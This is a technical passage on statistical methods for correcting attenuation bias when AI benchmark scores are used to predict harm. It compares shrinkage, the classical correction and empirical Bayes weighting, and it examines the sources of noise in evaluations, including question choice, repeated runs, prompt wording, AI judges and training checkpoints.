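Before correcting anything, the analyst should check whether the scores have already been shrunk. If a developer publishes the shrunken scores from the example and an analyst mistakes them for raw scores, shrinking them by 0.45 a second time gives a slope of 44 instead of 20. The classical correction can produce an even larger error if the developer also publishes posterior variances, which describe the uncertainty that remains after shrinking, and the analyst treats them as the error variances of raw scores. The shrunken scores have a variance of 0.0045 and an average posterior variance of 0.0055, so subtracting the second from the first gives a negative denominator and a slope with the wrong sign. With 156 tasks per model, the mistake is harder to notice because the slope is a plausible 23.6.

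The Epoch Capabilities Index is a less obvious case. Epoch AI combines results on 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They assume that a model's result on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. They then find the capabilities, difficulties and curve steepnesses that best fit 1,324 results from 179 models. The fit includes L2 regularisation, which discourages large estimates by penalising their squares. A penalty on the capabilities acts much like shrinkage, and it generally has the most effect on models with few results. Ho and colleagues leave out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

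Even so, this regularisation does not correct the slope in a regression of harm on the index, which still needs a correction for noise. Its default strength is fixed at 0.1, whereas empirical Bayes would estimate the amount of shrinkage from the noise and the spread between models. The scale of the index also removes any shrinkage common to all the models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to these two. If the penalty shrank the gaps between all the capabilities by a tenth, fixing those two scores would restore them.

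Epoch AI's published intervals could supply the noise variances, to the extent that they reflect noise. It gives a 90 percent interval 5.1 points wide for OpenAI's o1-mini and 2.8 points wide for o1. The noise variance for o1-mini would then be about three times that for o1, so the analyst should use the classical correction or a common weight.

Regularisation can also change a slope for reasons unrelated to noise. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a mistake in the regularisation lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and had a smaller effect on earlier models. Regressing an outcome on the corrected horizons would give a somewhat different slope from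 regressing it on the old ones, even though the models had taken the same tests.

HiBayES, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, does produce shrunken estimates, and it is designed to work even for evaluations with 20 or fewer results (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It fits hierarchical models, which estimate many related quantities together and use information about each to estimate the others. For example, a low score on one reasoning benchmark influences the estimate for another. The proof for equal noise does not cover this method, because an AI model's estimate on one test depends partly on its own results on other tests, instead of simply being shrunk toward the average model.

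Hierarchical models help with small samples. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared them with three simpler methods. On a benchmark of agent tasks, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters of results. But this result concerns only the accuracy of the estimates. An analyst who wants to predict harm from them should go back to the raw pass counts.

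Bayesian pass rates are shrunken too, but usually by the wrong amount for a regression. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose running each question N times and treating every success probability from zero to one as equally likely beforehand. For pass/fail answers, this has the same effect as adding two imaginary attempts at each question, one of them successful. The published score is then

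(N × average accuracy + 1) / (N + 2)

They prove that this ranks models exactly as average accuracy does. But its weight, N/(N + 2), depends only on N, the number of attempts per question, and not on how much the models differ. With one attempt at each of the example's 20 tasks, the weight is a third, and a regression on these scores would give a slope of 27 instead of the true 20. Anyone who knows N can reverse the formula and recover the raw average.

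Some empirical Bayes methods leave the score itself unshrunken. In *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate how often one language model's answers beat another's, using many automatic judgments and a few trusted labels. They shrink their estimate of the automatic judge's bias and subtract the result from the win rate. Under their assumptions, the remaining error is unrelated to the true win rate, like ordinary noise, so an analyst who used these win rates to predict harm would still need to correct the slope.

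Other researchers carry the uncertainty forward by using many random draws of each model's capability. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) computes a price index for AI services for each draw and then combines the results. This accounts for uncertainty in the capabilities, but it wouldn't necessarily remove attenuation from a regression of harm on capability. Suppose the analyst in the example draws each model's pass rate from its posterior distribution, without using the harm data. The draws have the same variance as the true pass rates, 0.010, but their covariance with harm is only 0.45 times that of the true pass rates. The average slope over many draws is therefore about 9, the same as the naive slope.

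If the documentation doesn't make clear whether or how much the published scores were shrunk, the analyst can test the same models on new tasks and regress the new raw scores on the published ones. For a test like the example's, the slope would be 0.45, the test's reliability, if the published scores were raw, and 1 if they were correctly shrunken. The Bayesian pass rates with one attempt per question would give a slope of 1.36 because they are shrunk too far. In all three cases, dividing the slope of harm on the published scores by the slope from this regression gives the true slope. For the Bayesian pass rates, that is 27.3/1.36, or 20. This is the same calculation as the split-half correction, with the published score as the instrument.

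## When some models are measured more precisely than others

Evaluation scores are rarely equally noisy, since one model may take a test once and another a hundred times. Economists disagree about whether a regression on individually weighted scores then gives the right slope. Chen and colleagues (revised February 2026) argue that it mostly does not. Xie (2025), in *Automatic Inference for Value-Added Regressions*, concludes that the regression "performs an automatic bias correction" and that the usual standard errors are valid.

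The two papers' theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Xie assumes precision independence, meaning that a model's noise level carries no information about its latent property or its harm rate. Chen and colleagues study what happens without that assumption.

### Two conditions for the right slope

Harm is Y = α + βμ + η, so the slope of harm on the shrunken score S has two parts:

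slope on S = β × Cov(μ, S)/Var(S) + Cov(η, S)/Var(S)

This equals β if Cov(μ, S)/Var(S) is one and Cov(η, S) is zero. Economists call the first condition forecast unbiasedness. It means that models whose shrunken scores differ by one point also differ, on average, by one point in the latent property. The second condition is exogeneity.

Besides Jacob and Lefgren's argument, researchers have defended shrinkage with one that Chen and colleagues trace to a 2014 study of teachers by Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff. It treats S as an instrument for μ. The instrumental-variables formula is

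β = Cov(Y, S) / Cov(μ, S)

Forecast unbiasedness makes the denominator equal to Var(S), which turns the formula into the ordinary slope of Y on S.

Both arguments also need exogeneity, the premise missing from earlier work. It doesn't follow from η being uncorrelated with the raw score, because the shrunken score also depends on σ through the weights. For example, a positive correlation between η and μ among models measured noisily can cancel a negative one among models measured precisely, but the two no longer cancel once shrinkage gives the groups different weights.

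Precision independence guarantees both conditions, but slightly weaker assumptions are enough. Forecast unbiasedness holds if the latent property has the same mean and variance at every noise level, whatever the shape of its distribution. Exogeneity holds if expected harm is the same straight-line function of the latent property at every noise level. Chen and colleagues say that without these requirements, the slope could be right only in special cases that a small change would break.

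### What Xie assumes

Xie assumes that the number of measurements is independent of the latent property, the noise and η. Xie also assumes that the noise variance is independent of the latent property and that, given the latent property, the noise is independent of η. The last assumption rules out a link between η and the noise variance, because that variance determines how widely the errors spread. Together, these assumptions amount to precision independence. Xie acknowledges that Chen and colleagues need weaker assumptions for the classical correction.

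According to Xie's main theorem, regressing on shrunken scores is as precise in large samples as regressing on the latent property itself. The theorem requires a second assumption, that scores become less noisy as the number of models grows. If the number of models quadruples, the number of tasks per model must roughly double. Under this assumption, every score eventually becomes precise, and the bias of the naive slope shrinks as fast as its standard error.

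This approximation is reasonable for long tests but poor for short ones. It implies that the naive slope falls short of β by a fraction equal to the average noise variance divided by Var(μ). In the pass-rate example from earlier sections, this fraction is 0.15 for a test with 156 tasks, so the approximation gives a naive slope of 85 percent of β, close to the actual 87 percent. With 20 tasks the fraction is 1.2, so the approximation gives the naive slope the wrong sign, when it is actually 45 percent of β. An analyst with 20-task scores shouldn't expect shrinkage to do as well as knowing the latent property.

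### When newer models have noisier scores

Suppose half the models in a regression are old and half are new. In arbitrary units, the latent property averages −1 among the older models and +1 among the newer ones, with a variance of 0.25 within each half. Evaluators have tested the older models so often that their scores contain no noise. They have given each newer model one short test, so its score has a noise variance of 5. In both halves, harm rises by one unit for each unit of the latent property, so β is 1.

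The variance of the latent property is 0.25 within the halves plus 1 between them, or 1.25. The average noise variance is 2.5, so the scores have a variance of 3.75. The naive slope is 1.25/3.75, or 0.33. The classical correction gives 1.25/(3.75 − 2.5), or 1.

With individual weights, the older models keep their scores. The newer models get a weight of 1.25/(1.25 + 5), or 0.2, which moves their average score from 1 to 0.2. The two halves now differ by only 1.2 units in score but still differ by 2 in harm rate. The covariance of harm and shrunken score is 0.75 and the variance of the shrunken scores is 0.59, so the slope is 1.27. This is 27 percent too steep, whereas the slope before shrinkage was much too flat.

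Exogeneity holds in this example, but forecast unbiasedness fails because shrinkage moves the newer models toward an average that is too low for them. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, found the same problem in the Opportunity Atlas, a set of estimates of how well children from poor families do as adults, by the neighbourhood where they grew up. One measure is the chance that a poor Black child grows up to have a high income. Its estimates are less precise in neighbourhoods with fewer such children. These neighbourhoods tend to be richer, and the children who grow up there do better. Standard shrinkage therefore pulls many of the best neighbourhoods toward an average that is too low for them. For a few measures, choosing neighbourhoods by shrunken estimates gave worse results than choosing by raw ones.

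Chen fixes this by letting the mean and variance of the prior depend on the noise. In the example with old and new models, this would shrink the newer models toward 1 instead of 0, with a weight of 0.25/5.25, or about 0.05. The slope would then be 1.

When two halves of the models differ only in their average and their noise, ordinary individual weights always make the slope too steep, whichever half is noisier. But the slope can be too flat if the latent property varies more in one half than in the other. For example, suppose the halves have the same average, but the latent property has a variance of 1.5 in the half with noise-free scores and 0.5 in the half with a noise variance of 1. If the true slope β is 1, individual weights give a slope of 0.93.

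An analyst therefore can't assume that the slope on shrunken scores is conservative. *Beyond the Null Effect* (2026), a study of how the quality of teachers' interactions with young children affects the children's development, uses shrunken quality scores and describes its slopes as conservative when some measurement error remains. That description is reasonable if precision independence holds, but otherwise the slope may be too steep.

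### When the same capability does more harm in some models

Exogeneity can fail even when the noise is unrelated to the latent property. Suppose developers test models with strong safeguards most thoroughly. Half the models have strong safeguards and noise-free scores, and their harm rises by 1 unit for each unit of capability. The other half have weak safeguards and a noise variance of 1, and their harm rises by 3 units for each unit of capability. Capability has the same mean and a variance of 1 in both halves.

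The true slope across all the models is 2, the average of 1 and 3. The scores have a variance of 1.5, so the naive slope is 2/1.5, or 1.33, and the classical correction gives 2/(1.5 − 0.5), or 2. Individual weights are 1 for the precise scores and 0.5 for the noisy ones, and the slope is the average of 1 and 3 with those weights:

(1 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) / (1 + 0.5) = 1.67

Regression on shrunken scores gives more weight to the models that evaluators measured precisely, and in those models harm increases less with capability. The estimate is still a weighted average of real slopes, but the weights depend on how much testing each model received. If evaluators later tested the weakly guarded models for longer, the estimate would rise toward 2 even though the models had not changed.

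| | True slope | Naive | Individual weights | Classical correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models are more capable and have noisier scores | 1 | 0.33 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Capability does more harm in models with noisier scores | 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |

A difference in the overall level of harm between models with noisy scores and models with precise ones is less of a problem. If each model with a noisy score caused 5 extra incidents regardless of its capability, the extra incidents would not bias the slope on shrunken scores unless the two groups also differed in average capability.

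These examples use extreme differences in noise, and milder differences affect the two cases unequally. Suppose half the models are tested on 20 tasks and half on 156, which gives weights of about 0.45 and 0.87. If the two halves differed in average capability as much as the older and newer models do, relative to the overall spread, the slope would be only about 5 percent too steep. But if harm rose three times as fast with capability among the models with short tests, the slope would be about 16 percent too flat, almost as large an error as in the table. With realistic test lengths, then, differences in how fast harm rises with capability are a bigger concern than differences in average capability.

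### Why a more flexible prior can't replace the assumption

Replacing the normal prior with a better one doesn't always correct the slope. Chen's method fixes the example with older and newer models, but not the example with safeguards, where the noise level predicts neither the mean nor the spread of capability. There, the method would choose the same weights as before, 1 and 0.5, and give the same incorrect slope of 1.67, even though every model's shrunken score would be an excellent estimate of its capability.

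The same limit applies to other priors. Chen and colleagues prove that no well-behaved estimator beats the classical correction in large samples. Their theorem assumes only that the noise is normal with a known variance, which may differ between models, and that the noise is unrelated to the outcome. Harm, the latent property and the noise variance can be related in almost any way. An empirical Bayes method with a more flexible prior either matches the correction or relies on a stronger assumption.

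An estimator becomes more precise by using extra facts about the data. If precision independence holds, the corrected slopes among precisely measured models and among noisily measured models estimate the same number. The analyst can then combine them and rely more on the precise one, which is what individual weights do. Without precision independence, the two slopes may differ, so relying more on one can change the answer. Chen and colleagues compare the second case to having exactly as many equations as unknowns, which leaves no spare equation to combine with the others.

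The result still holds if we assume that each model's measured outcome is also normally distributed around its true value. But if we assume precision independence, Chen and colleagues note that some methods are more precise than regression on shrunken scores. The theorem also applies only to large samples, so it does not rule out small-sample improvements such as Fuller's.

The classical correction loses little precision when noise differs moderately across models. In the example with 20 tasks for half the models and 156 for the rest, suppose precision independence holds and most of the variation in harm has causes other than the latent property. The large-sample variance of the slope is then inversely proportional to the average weight (0.66) for individual-weight shrinkage and to the common weight (0.60) for the classical correction. Individual weights therefore reduce the standard error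 by only about 5 percent.

### Simulations that favour each side

Chen and colleagues compared the methods in simulations based on 10,058 neighbourhoods (census tracts) from the Opportunity Atlas. They kept the real relationship between noise and mobility, and made the outcome depend on mobility, the logarithm of the noise and chance. The classical correction had a smaller mean squared error in almost every setting. In one setting, a one-standard-deviation increase in mobility raised the outcome by 0.2, and the same increase in the log of the noise raised it by 0.05. There, the mean squared error of the slope on shrunken estimates was about 78 times that of the classical correction, so its typical error was almost nine times as large.

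The factor of 78 reflects the sample size as well as the bias. With 10,058 neighbourhoods, chance moves the corrected slope very little, so even a moderate bias looks large by comparison. Chance errors grow as the sample shrinks while the bias stays the same, so with 50 neighbourhoods the factor would be only about 1.4 if chance affected both methods equally.

Xie ran simulations with small samples in which precision independence held. The latent property had a variance of 1, the true slope was 1, and the noise in a single measurement had an average variance of 5.5. With 50 units and 10 measurements of each, the slopes had these typical errors (root mean squared errors, calculated from Xie's results):

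| Regressor | Typical error of the slope | How often the 95 percent interval contained the true slope |
|---|---|---|
| Latent property itself | 0.15 | 94.7 percent |
| Individual-weight shrinkage | 0.21 | 91.9 percent |
| Common-weight shrinkage | 0.33 | 87.8 percent |
| Raw score | 0.38 | 27.7 percent |

Common-weight shrinkage is equivalent to the classical correction, so this result clearly favors individual weights over that correction, at a sample size much closer to what an AI analyst would have. Xie did not include small-sample modifications of the classical correction, which might have narrowed the gap. With 1,000 units and 20 measurements each, the typical error was 0.041 for individual weights and 0.044 for a common weight.

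These figures indicate how much bias an analyst could accept in exchange for the extra precision. In the simulation with 50 units, a failure of precision independence would have to bias the slope by about 25 percent before individual weights lost their advantage in mean squared error, assuming the variance of the slope estimate stayed the same. With 1,000 units, a bias of about 1.6 percent would be enough. The case for the classical correction is therefore very strong in large samples. In small samples, it depends on how badly precision independence fails, and small samples also provide the least evidence about that.

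Xie also tested simpler individual weights, which depend on the number of measurements but ignore differences in their noise. These worked well when the number of measurements was unrelated to the noise. When noisier units had more measurements, as they might if researchers measured them more often to compensate, the slope was too steep. Weights that used a separate noise estimate for each unit avoided this problem.

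### Patents, teachers and employers

The true slope is rarely known in real data, but we can still check whether the choice of method matters. Chen and colleagues revisited a study of 4,615 American patent examiners, which tested whether lenient examiners grant patents that later receive more citations. The study measured leniency by the change in a patent's number of claims, or in its words per claim, between application and grant. Stricter examiners tend to reduce the number of claims and make each one longer. The table shows the slopes for citations within three years, with standard errors in parentheses.

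| Measure of leniency | Naive | Individual weights | Classical correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in number of claims | 2.92 (0.78) | 5.71 (1.11) | 4.31 (2.20) |
| Change in words per claim | −3.31 (0.54) | −3.95 (0.61) | −3.90 (0.81) |

For the number of claims, using individual weights nearly doubles the naive slope, while the classical correction raises it by about half. We would expect this pattern if shrinkage overcorrected. But the two corrected slopes differ by 1.4, which is less than the standard error of the classical one, so the table alone isn't enough to show that shrinkage went wrong. The two methods nearly agree for words per claim, and they give similar answers when the outcome is whether a company that specialises in patent lawsuits bought the patent and sued over it.

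In a second application, to teachers in a low-income country, the choice of weights made little difference. The original study had found that teachers who raised test scores more earned higher salaries in private schools but not in public ones, and the classical correction supported the same conclusion. The shrinkage weights did not appear to be strongly related to teacher quality. The small differences in results came mostly from how each method estimated the variance of teacher quality. In the original procedure, that estimate and the noise variance did not add up to the variance of the raw estimates. An analyst should check that they do before considering the choice of weights.

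Chen and colleagues also tried applying the split-half method to the teachers' scores without splitting any data. For each teacher, they drew a random number from a normal distribution and made two new scores, one by adding it to the original score and the other by subtracting it. If the random number has the same variance as the noise in the original score, and that noise is normal, the errors in the two new scores are independent, so one score can serve as an instrument for the other. This could help an analyst who has access only to published scores and standard errors.

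Xie tested shrinkage on data from an experiment in which researchers sent employers fictitious job applications with distinctively Black or White names, in five waves. For 70 large firms, Xie used the racial gap in callbacks in one wave to predict the gap two waves later. If discrimination at each firm is stable, the slope should be close to 1. The raw gaps gave slopes of 0.15, 0.09 and 0.42 for the three pairs of waves, and the shrunken gaps gave 0.99, 0.88 and 2.19. With shrinkage, the slope was very close to 1 for the first two pairs and too high for the third, where the standard error was 0.96. This is good evidence that shrinking the gaps was better than using the raw ones, but Xie did not report the classical correction for comparison.

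### Pass rates

The noise variance of a pass rate, p(1 − p)/n, depends on the true pass rate p, so pass rates violate precision independence by construction. Whether this causes a problem depends on how the analyst chooses the weights.

A common shortcut is to estimate each model's noise variance from its own score, as X(1 − X)/(n − 1), and put it into the usual formula for normal data. This estimate works for the classical correction, but it distorts the individual weights because scores close to 0 or 1 look more precise than scores in the middle and so shrink less. In the 20-task example, the weight rises from 0.43 for a model that passes 10 tasks to 1 for a model that passes all 20. If the true rates follow a beta distribution, these weights give a slope of 17.6 instead of 20.

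The error is worse when passes are rare. Suppose the true pass rates follow a beta distribution with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.06. A model that fails all 20 tasks gets an estimated noise variance of zero, so its score stays at zero, although the true pass rate of such models averages more than 5 percent. The scores of models that pass more tasks than average shrink too much. The slope is about 14.9 instead of 20. The naive slope would be 9.1, so this type of shrinkage removes only about half of the attenuation.

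Xie's advice to use a separate noise estimate for each unit does not apply to short pass/fail tests. The proof relies on the estimated noise variance being independent of the random error in the average, which is true of normal data. For pass/fail data with equal test lengths, the estimated noise variance is calculated entirely from the score, so it depends on that error. The problem is smaller on longer tests. With 156 tasks and an average pass rate of 0.5, the slope would be only about 1 percent too flat.

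Beta-binomial shrinkage, which adds the same number of imaginary tasks, M, to every model's results, avoids the problem. The weight is n/(n + M). When every model has the same number of tasks, this is a common weight, so the slope equals the classical correction, provided that the analyst estimates M from the same variances:

M = average of p(1 − p) / Var(μ)

M is 24 in both pass-rate examples. Choosing M by this formula gives the right slope even if the true pass rates don't follow a beta distribution. Noise still varies with the true pass rate, but this doesn't bias the slope because the weights don't depend on the true pass rate.

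If the number of tasks differs between models, the beta-binomial weights differ too. The slope is still correct if the number of tasks is independent of a model's latent property and, given that property, of its harm rate. This condition is more practical than precision independence because evaluators choose the number of tasks. Assigning longer tests at random would satisfy it, but giving them to the models that seem most dangerous might not.

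Another option is to transform the pass rates so that they are about equally noisy. Walters describes the arcsine transformation, which replaces X with the inverse sine of √X. Its noise variance is approximately 1/(4n), whatever the true pass rate, so if all the tests are the same length, every model gets the same shrinkage weight. But the slope now measures the change in harm per unit of the transformed pass rate, which is harder to interpret. A one-point change in the pass rate near 10 percent changes the transformed value about 1.7 times as much as one near 50 percent. The variance approximation is poor for short tests with pass rates close to 0 or 1.

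### Checking whether noise predicts capability or harm

An analyst can test precision independence by regressing both the score and the outcome on log σ, where σ is the score's standard error. If the condition holds, both slopes should be close to zero. When Chen and colleagues ran the test on outcomes in the patent data, a tenfold increase in σ went with 0.75 fewer citations (standard error 0.14) but had no detectable relation to lawsuits. This matches the earlier finding that shrinkage and the classical correction gave noticeably different estimates for citations but not for lawsuits. To check whether the spread of the latent property depends on the noise, Walters suggests a further regression with (X − m)² − σ² as the outcome, which on average equals the variance of the latent property.

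For pass rates, these regressions can produce false positives. If all models had a true pass rate of 10 percent, those that passed more tasks by luck would have both higher scores and higher estimated standard errors, so scores would appear to depend on log σ. Regressing scores and outcomes on the logarithm of the number of tasks is safer, because luck in the test does not affect that number.

The regressions can also miss a real problem. In the example with safeguards, the two halves have the same average and spread of capability and the same average harm, so all three tests would show no difference, yet shrinkage gives a slope of 1.67 instead of 2. The analyst can detect this by applying the classical correction separately to models with precise scores and models with noisy scores, then comparing the slopes. Another check is to compare the classical slope for the whole sample with the slope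 on shrunken scores, bootstrapping the standard error of the difference.

With few models, neither comparison has much power. For 15 models with 20 tasks each and a true slope of 20, the corrected slope has a standard error of more than 10 even if the latent property predicts harm perfectly. An analyst therefore could not reliably distinguish it from a slope of 10 among 15 models with longer tests. In a sample that small, how evaluators chose which models to test more thoroughly is better evidence about precision independence than any of these regressions.

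## How noisy AI evaluation scores are

Both the classical correction and shrinkage need an estimate of the noise variance, and the right estimate depends on how the analyst defines the latent property. For example, a model may score lower on the questions in a test than it would on other questions about the same skill. That difference is noise if the analyst wants to measure the broad skill, but part of the latent property if the analyst cares about those exact questions. The analyst faces similar choices about the wording of the prompt, the judge that grades the answers and the version of the model tested.

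### Questions and repeated runs

*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates two properties that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's average success on the benchmark's questions, and generalized accuracy is its average success on the wider universe of similar questions. The choice of questions adds noise to an estimate of generalized accuracy but not to one of benchmark accuracy, so a clear difference between two models on a benchmark may not be good evidence that they would differ on other similar questions.

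*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions. One model gets 50 right and another gets 52, and each model gives the same answers every time. Repeating the test would reproduce the gap exactly, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse it, because the random choice of questions gives each model's total a standard deviation of about 5. The gap would be meaningful only if those 100 questions were all that mattered, as in a driving test whose questions are public.

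Users rarely ask a benchmark's exact questions, so an analyst who wants to predict harm usually needs generalized accuracy. An exception would be a test made up of the specific tasks a regulator wants to rule out.

Random variation in a model's answers is noise under both definitions, and averaging over repeated runs reduces it. It can be a larger source of noise than the choice of questions. When Wang compared pairs of models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from a single run.

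Luck between runs and the choice of problems were closer in size as sources of noise in *GIM*. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) ran most models five times on its 820 reasoning problems and estimated each model's ability in logits, a scale based on the logarithm of the odds of success. The models' abilities spanned about 3 logits. A single run differed from the average of all runs by a median of 0.05 logits and at most about 0.30. Estimates from the 615 public problems and the 205 private ones differed by a median of 0.13 logits. If the two sets are equivalent, as they appear to be, that gap implies that the noise in full-benchmark estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.08 logits. After five runs, luck between runs would account for only about a fifth of the noise variance, and the choice of problems for most of the rest.

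The published 95 percent intervals for GIM, about ±0.05 logits, are narrower than this noise suggests. One likely reason is that the formula treats five judges' grades of the same answer as independent evidence. An analyst who estimated the noise variance from those intervals would subtract only about a tenth as much as one who estimated it from the public–private gap.

Repeated runs can also make a test look perfectly consistent when it isn't. When Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, first asked AI judges to grade the same answers several times, the software returned stored copies of the earlier response in 99.8 percent of cases, so the run-to-run noise appeared to be zero until unique response identifiers revealed the mistake.

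### Prompt wording and format

Prompt wording counts as noise when the analyst wants an average over many possible wordings and the test used only a few. Li and Ni propose a rule for deciding this before looking at the data. If the reported result specifies a setting, as "two-shot accuracy" does, each setting defines its own latent property. If it doesn't, and the versions are interchangeable, the analyst averages over them. In doubtful cases, Li and Ni keep the settings separate, because separating two settings that agree only loses some precision.

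Li and Ni tested models with 16 prompt configurations, made from four wordings of the instructions and four orders of the answer options. They ran each configuration with no solved examples in the prompt and again with two. Adding the examples reversed which model scored higher in 16 of 270 pairwise comparisons across four benchmarks. In 15 of those 16 cases, averaging the two settings would still have produced a single winner. An analyst who used the averaged scores to predict harm could therefore get a precise estimate that describes neither setting. The format of the examples also mattered, since one model's sharp drop on science questions disappeared when Li and Ni presented the examples as earlier turns in a chat.

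Prompt wording often has a small effect on scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested four prompt variants on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and average accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 percent. Prompts accounted for 2.7 percent of the error variance in the overall average. Messing also cites earlier work in which formatting changes moved accuracy by 76 points, so an analyst can't assume that the effect will be small on a new test.

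### AI judges and generalizability theory

Many evaluations use another AI model to grade the answers. Judges differ in how strict they are, and they may also disagree about which models are better. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed a method for separating these effects, called generalizability theory, for educational tests in the 1970s. It treats each grade as a sum of parts:

- an effect of the model, which is the latent property;
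- an effect of the question, which is harder or easier for every model;
- an effect of the judge, who is stricter or more lenient with every model;
- interactions, such as a question that is unusually hard for one model, or a judge who favours one model more than other judges do;
- luck that changes from run to run.

Researchers estimate these parts by having several judges grade every model on every question, preferably more than once. The variance of each part measures how much it contributes to the differences between grades.

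When every model faces the same questions and judges, the question and judge effects move all the scores together. Only the parts that differ between models add noise to the spread of scores. With I questions, J judges and R repeated gradings, the noise variance is

V(model × question)/I + V(model × judge)/J + V(model × question × judge)/(IJ) + V(run)/(IJR)

More questions shrink every term except V(model × judge)/J. With a single judge, reliability therefore can't rise above

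Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + V(model × judge))

however many questions the test contains.

Anand measured this ceiling with 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations). The study used nine AI judges that each graded open-ended answers from 0 to 5, three times per answer. On questions from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, the latent property had a variance of 0.044, compared with a model-by-question variance of 0.286 and a three-way variance of 0.267. The ceiling of 0.60 implies a model-by-judge variance of about 0.029. With 30 questions and one judge, the total noise variance was about 0.051, and more than half of it came from the judge's preferences among models. Increasing the number of questions to 300 would raise reliability from 0.46 to only about 0.58. Keeping 30 questions and adding a second judge would raise it slightly more.

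The ceiling depends on which judges an evaluator might have chosen. Three of the nine judges were a deliberately weak model, an older model and a duplicate of another judge, and every ceiling was higher without them.

| Questions | Reliability with 30 questions and one judge, from nine | Ceiling for one judge, from nine | Ceiling for one judge, from six current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
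| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Questions selected to separate systems | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

If an analyst regressed harm on MT-Bench scores from one current judge, the uncorrected slope would be about 20 percent too flat, even with unlimited questions. Comparing scores between two halves of the questions would not reveal this error, so the analyst needs at least two judges to estimate how much the judge contributes to it.

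The ceiling also depends on the unit of analysis. Much of the variation between Anand's systems came from their prompt configurations. When Anand treated the model as the unit, the nine-judge ceiling for MT-Bench fell from 0.60 to 0.40. The lower figure is more relevant to an analyst who has one harm rate for each released model.

A better grading method can raise the ceiling using fewer resources than adding judges would. In a matched comparison, MT-Bench's instructions, which use a 10-point scale and reference answers for some questions, raised it from 0.62 to 0.80. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised it to 0.986, although this estimate used only 11 systems. Pairwise grading also added an error, because systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answers came first. This advantage varied between systems, so evaluators need to present each pair in both orders.

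Judges agreed much more closely on GIM, where most problems have a detailed list of grading criteria. They differed in leniency by up to 8.2 percentage points, but ability estimates from different judges correlated at 0.996 on average. Patel and colleagues adjusted for each judge's leniency, so a model could get a comparable score from any of the five judges. The low ceilings for MT-Bench therefore don't apply to AI judges in general.

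AI judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) found that the majority vote of a panel of AI judges was wrong on 19 to 37 percent of items, depending on the benchmark. Judges with similar training can make the same mistakes, and adding more of these judges does not remove those mistakes. On a summarisation task, Anand found that using more articles and judges raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the rank correlation with human experts only from 0.60 to 0.71. Errors that all the judges share are systematic, so the noise variance does not include them.

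### Training checkpoints

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and the score varies somewhat between them. This variation is noise if the developer tested an earlier checkpoint than the one it released, or if the analyst is studying a training method rather than one model. Otherwise, the evaluators tested the same version that users get, so the variation is not noise.

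*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of noise as part of an analysis of 465 models and 30 benchmarks. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a set of science questions varied by up to 1.7 percentage points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. By comparison, the standard error on a 20-task test is about 11 points.

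One study defined a benchmark's signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores and its noise as the standard deviation of scores across the final checkpoints, both divided by the average score. It then checked whether small models from an existing collection covering 25 training datasets ranked in the same order as larger models trained on the same data. The ratio of signal to noise explained 63 percent of the variation between benchmarks in how often the rankings matched. Neither signal nor noise was a good predictor alone. For example, a benchmark with little noise doesn't help rank models that all score about the same.

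A signal-to-noise ratio uses the full range of scores, while reliability uses their variance, so we can only roughly convert one to the other. The range of 25 normally distributed scores averages about 3.9 standard deviations, so a ratio of 10 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.85. But every checkpoint answers the same questions, so this figure leaves out the error that comes from which questions happen to be in the benchmark. An analyst who used it to correct a slope would usually correct too little.

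### Noise that all the models share

An analyst can also subtract too much, because the standard error of a score includes luck that all the models share when they take the same tasks.

Suppose all the models take the same 20 tasks. We can write each score as

X = μ + s + e

where s is the shared luck and e is the luck specific to one model. In repeated draws of tasks, the noise variance for any one model is Var(s) + Var(e). But on the test that the models actually took, s is the same number for all of them, so the variance across models is only Var(μ) + Var(e).

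Let the per-model noise variance be 0.012, as in the earlier example, with 0.005 of it shared across models and 0.007 specific to each model. The latent property has a variance of 0.010, and adding the model-specific noise gives the scores a variance of 0.017 across models. The covariance of harm and score is still 0.2.

| Noise variance subtracted | Denominator | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | 11.8 |
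| Full per-model variance, 0.012 | 0.005 | 40 |
| Model-specific variance, 0.007 | 0.010 | 20 |

Subtracting the full 0.012 from the variance of the scores makes the estimated slope twice as large as it should be. Common-weight shrinkage has the same effect if the analyst uses the same noise variance, because it multiplies each score's distance from the mean by 0.29 instead of 0.59. The error is worse when models are similar. If the latent property had a variance of only 0.0025, the scores would have a variance of 0.0095. Subtracting 0.012 would then make the slope's denominator negative, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that the scores contained no information.

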